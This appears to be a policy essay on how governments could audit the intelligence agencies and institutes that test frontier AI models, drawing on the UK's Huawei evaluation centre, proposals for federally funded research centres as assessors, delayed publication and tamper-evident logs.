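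The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to examine counterterrorism programmes. It has access to classified records, and its 2014 report on the phone-records programme found little evidence that the programme had prevented attacks. It held a public forum on AI in national security in July 2024. In January 2025, Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum and spent the rest of that year without one. New appointments alone wouldn't be enough for the board to oversee AI testing, because its remit is efforts against terrorism, which doesn't obviously include testing a model's hacking skills.

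The best available option is probably for the intelligence committees to request a GAO audit and for the NSA's inspector general to supply the operational records. Starting the audit wouldn't require a new law, but the NSA would have to cooperate.

### The Congress that sits from January

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, which makes such a request more likely. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

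The questions are already written. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 3 August, five Democrats, including Warner, asked the administration to explain:

- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority;
- how a company can see the evidence against its model, answer it and appeal;
- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and treat comparable developers alike;
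- how they record changes that they ask a developer to make to a model.

The senators offered to receive part of the answer in a classified annex. They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns in June, but argued that unpredictable restrictions were driving customers towards Chinese models. They could only ask for information while they were in the minority. As committee chairs, Democrats can call witnesses and demand documents, although an administration can delay for months by resisting a subpoena.

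New legislation is less certain. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the election had made strong AI laws much more likely, but Trump could still veto them, and an override would need two-thirds of both houses. The proposals the Congressional Research Service described in July, such as a bill to require evaluation of certain models before release, would mostly check developers. Congress could require a yearly GAO audit of the testers through the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed one in 2020, and Congress overrode him.

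### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, different bodies oversee UK AISI and GCHQ. UK AISI belongs to the science and technology department, so the House of Commons science committee can question its leaders and the National Audit Office can examine its spending, but the committee's members don't routinely see secret material. GCHQ answers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members of Parliament do see secret material. It also answers to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who reviews how GCHQ uses its surveillance powers and how it decides which software flaws to keep secret. The American process for deciding which flaws to keep secret lacks such a check.

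If UK AISI passed a model to GCHQ, a different set of overseers would become responsible for it, and neither set might see everything that was done with the model. The Intelligence and Security Committee has complained for years that the government won't extend the committee's remit to security work in ordinary departments. Adding UK AISI to that remit would be an easy improvement.

In the EU, developers can challenge the European Commission's decisions in court, where judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about how the Commission behaves, and the European Court of Auditors examines its spending. The Commission has no foreign intelligence service, so it has less temptation to misuse a model. But the AI Act doesn't cover national security, so if a member state's intelligence agency obtained a model, these bodies would have little say over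 how the agency used it.

### The centre that examined Huawei

The closest working precedent comes from Britain, where for several years the government published reports on secret tests of a company's products.

By 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, had become a big supplier to BT and other British phone companies. That year it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre. Its staff, who were British nationals with high-level security clearances, searched the company's equipment and source code for flaws and reported their findings to Huawei, the phone companies and GCHQ.

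The Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded in 2014 by creating an oversight board, which reported each year to the prime minister's national security adviser. GCHQ's head of cybersecurity chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments and phone companies.

Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors, who had security clearances, looked at who controlled the centre's budget, hiring and purchasing. They also checked how it chose products to evaluate, whether Huawei gave it the help it needed and whether anyone had interfered with its reports. They repeatedly found no major concerns.

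The board's public reports were blunt. In 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that the centre had dealt with the risks to national security. The 2019 report gave examples of Huawei's poor engineering. One piece of mobile network software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and with known flaws. The centre also had trouble confirming that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building software from the source code was so disorderly. The report said British officials did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

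The 2020 report disclosed that the centre had found a flaw of "national significance" the year before, and that phone companies had taken extraordinary measures to protect their networks. Huawei had fixed the flaw but introduced another major problem in doing so. The board withheld the details until the danger had passed, and even then left out anything that would help an attacker.

In July 2020 the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions would have forced Huawei to use unfamiliar chips, and officials doubted they could manage the risks. The centre's work gave both sides of the argument about Huawei much better evidence, though it didn't settle the dispute.

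Several parts of this arrangement would work for AI. The independence audit is the most useful, because the auditors didn't need to understand telecoms equipment to find out who was hiring the testers and editing their reports. Auditors doing the same for CAISI would have asked who ordered the halt in June and why. Model testers also face a problem like the one with Huawei's source code, because they have to confirm that the developer releases the same model they examined. The reports suggest that a government can publish serious criticism of a sensitive product every year without teaching anyone how to attack it.

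The biggest difference is that the British centre checked a company, while an AI version would have to check a government agency. Huawei put up with the centre because it wanted to keep selling in Britain. The NSA has no such reason to accept an auditor, so Congress or the president would have to impose one. Ernst & Young checked only that the centre was independent of Huawei. Nobody on the board was checking GCHQ, which learned about unrepaired flaws in equipment that phone companies used worldwide. An AI version would need to audit the testers' independence from the intelligence agencies as well as from developers.

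A yearly report would also be slow. By the time an auditor described a mistake in testing one model, its developer would probably have released several more. Quarterly reports would suit AI better.

### Federally funded research centres

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published the most developed American proposal. In it, Mingyan Liu recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the government's AI evaluation standards. These non-profits do long-term research for government sponsors. She suggests four: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

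They already have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, where outside assessors check cloud services before agencies approve them. Liu accepts that another step would take time and money but thinks both are manageable.

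The plan's weakness is that a centre can take no money from developers and still depend on the government. The Pentagon funds these centres and, under the plan, would also choose among them. The Center for Communications and Computing is an especially odd choice because its sponsor is the NSA, and it has worked on the agency's codes for decades. Its mathematicians might be excellent judges of a benchmark, but they would be assessing their main customer's work.

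Another risk is that an outside assessor's records can be just as useful to the government as the original tester's. The Software Engineering Institute has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988, which is good preparation for that role. But it also did Pentagon-funded research on breaking the anonymity of people who used Tor, a network for private browsing. In 2016, a federal judge confirmed that law enforcement had subpoenaed the researchers' findings and used them to identify a criminal suspect.

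These objections weaken the plan but don't defeat it. Review by a centre that the NSA doesn't sponsor would still make it more likely that errors are found. Congress could improve the plan by having the GAO choose and pay the assessors and letting them report their findings directly to the intelligence committees. Even then, the assessors would mainly establish whether the tests were valid, and wouldn't see whether an operational team had borrowed the model.

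Liu's other proposal is simpler. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, a rule might admit any company that runs a power grid above a certain size and has staff who can handle the model safely. A company that met the criteria but didn't get access would then have specific grounds for complaint. Publishing the criteria would expose no test questions, so it is hard to think of a good security reason to refuse.

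### Delayed reports, logs and a second government

Much of what the NSA learns about a model loses its sensitivity quickly, because open-weight models usually catch up in hacking ability within about seven months. The NSA could wait six months after a model's release, then publish the model's overall score, the dates of the review, any conditions and the name of the official responsible. It could keep the test questions secret for reuse. Outsiders could then check whether models with similar scores had received similar treatment. Publishing after six months would be too late to help a developer whose launch the government had wrongly delayed, so developers would still need a way to appeal. Unrepaired flaws, and the kind of mathematical weakness involved in the encryption episode, would have to stay secret for longer.

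Tamper-evident logs would help an auditor find out what the testers did. For each entry, software calculates a fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint. If somebody later altered entry 500 in a log of 10,000, every fingerprint from that point on would stop matching. The agency could send the latest fingerprint to a congressional committee each day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the entries, but the committee could use it to detect whether the agency had rewritten them before an inspection. Web browsers already use public logs built on a similar principle to catch fraudulent website certificates.

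A log like this can't show that its entries are true or that staff recorded everything. If a team copies the weights to another machine and works there, the log may record the copying but not the work that follows. The method works best when the model can't leave the logged machine.

A second government's testers can check the first's results from outside its chain of command. UK AISI and CAISI's joint work on Kimi K3 shows that they can agree on methods and publish quickly, at least when the model is Chinese and anyone can download it. Washington's September request to test American models first shows how easily a government can delay the testers who would check its results. Britain would also be a poor judge of how the NSA uses a model, because GCHQ is the NSA's closest partner and receives much of its intelligence.

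### More auditors, more people who know

Each of these checks, except perhaps the published criteria, means more people learn secrets or more secret information gets written down. The Trenchant and Vault 7 thefts both involved people who had already passed vetting, so a clearance doesn't guarantee that someone will protect secrets.

The risk that auditors add depends on how many people already have access. Suppose 200 government staff have access to a model and each has a one in 2,000 chance of leaking it in a year (invented figures). The chance of at least one leak is about 9.5%, and adding five auditors raises it only to 9.7%. If an auditor found 50 staff who didn't need access, removing their access would reduce the risk by more than the auditors added.

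The risk is larger when auditors have access to information from several agencies or developers. An auditor who compares the treatment of five companies could know something about all of them, more than a tester who may know only one company's secrets. Most comparisons don't need that much detail, however. Auditors can check for equal treatment using scores and dates, and a committee that receives log fingerprints learns no secrets. Only the auditors who check how an agency uses a model need to see the agency's operations, and the inspector general's staff already have the clearances to do that.
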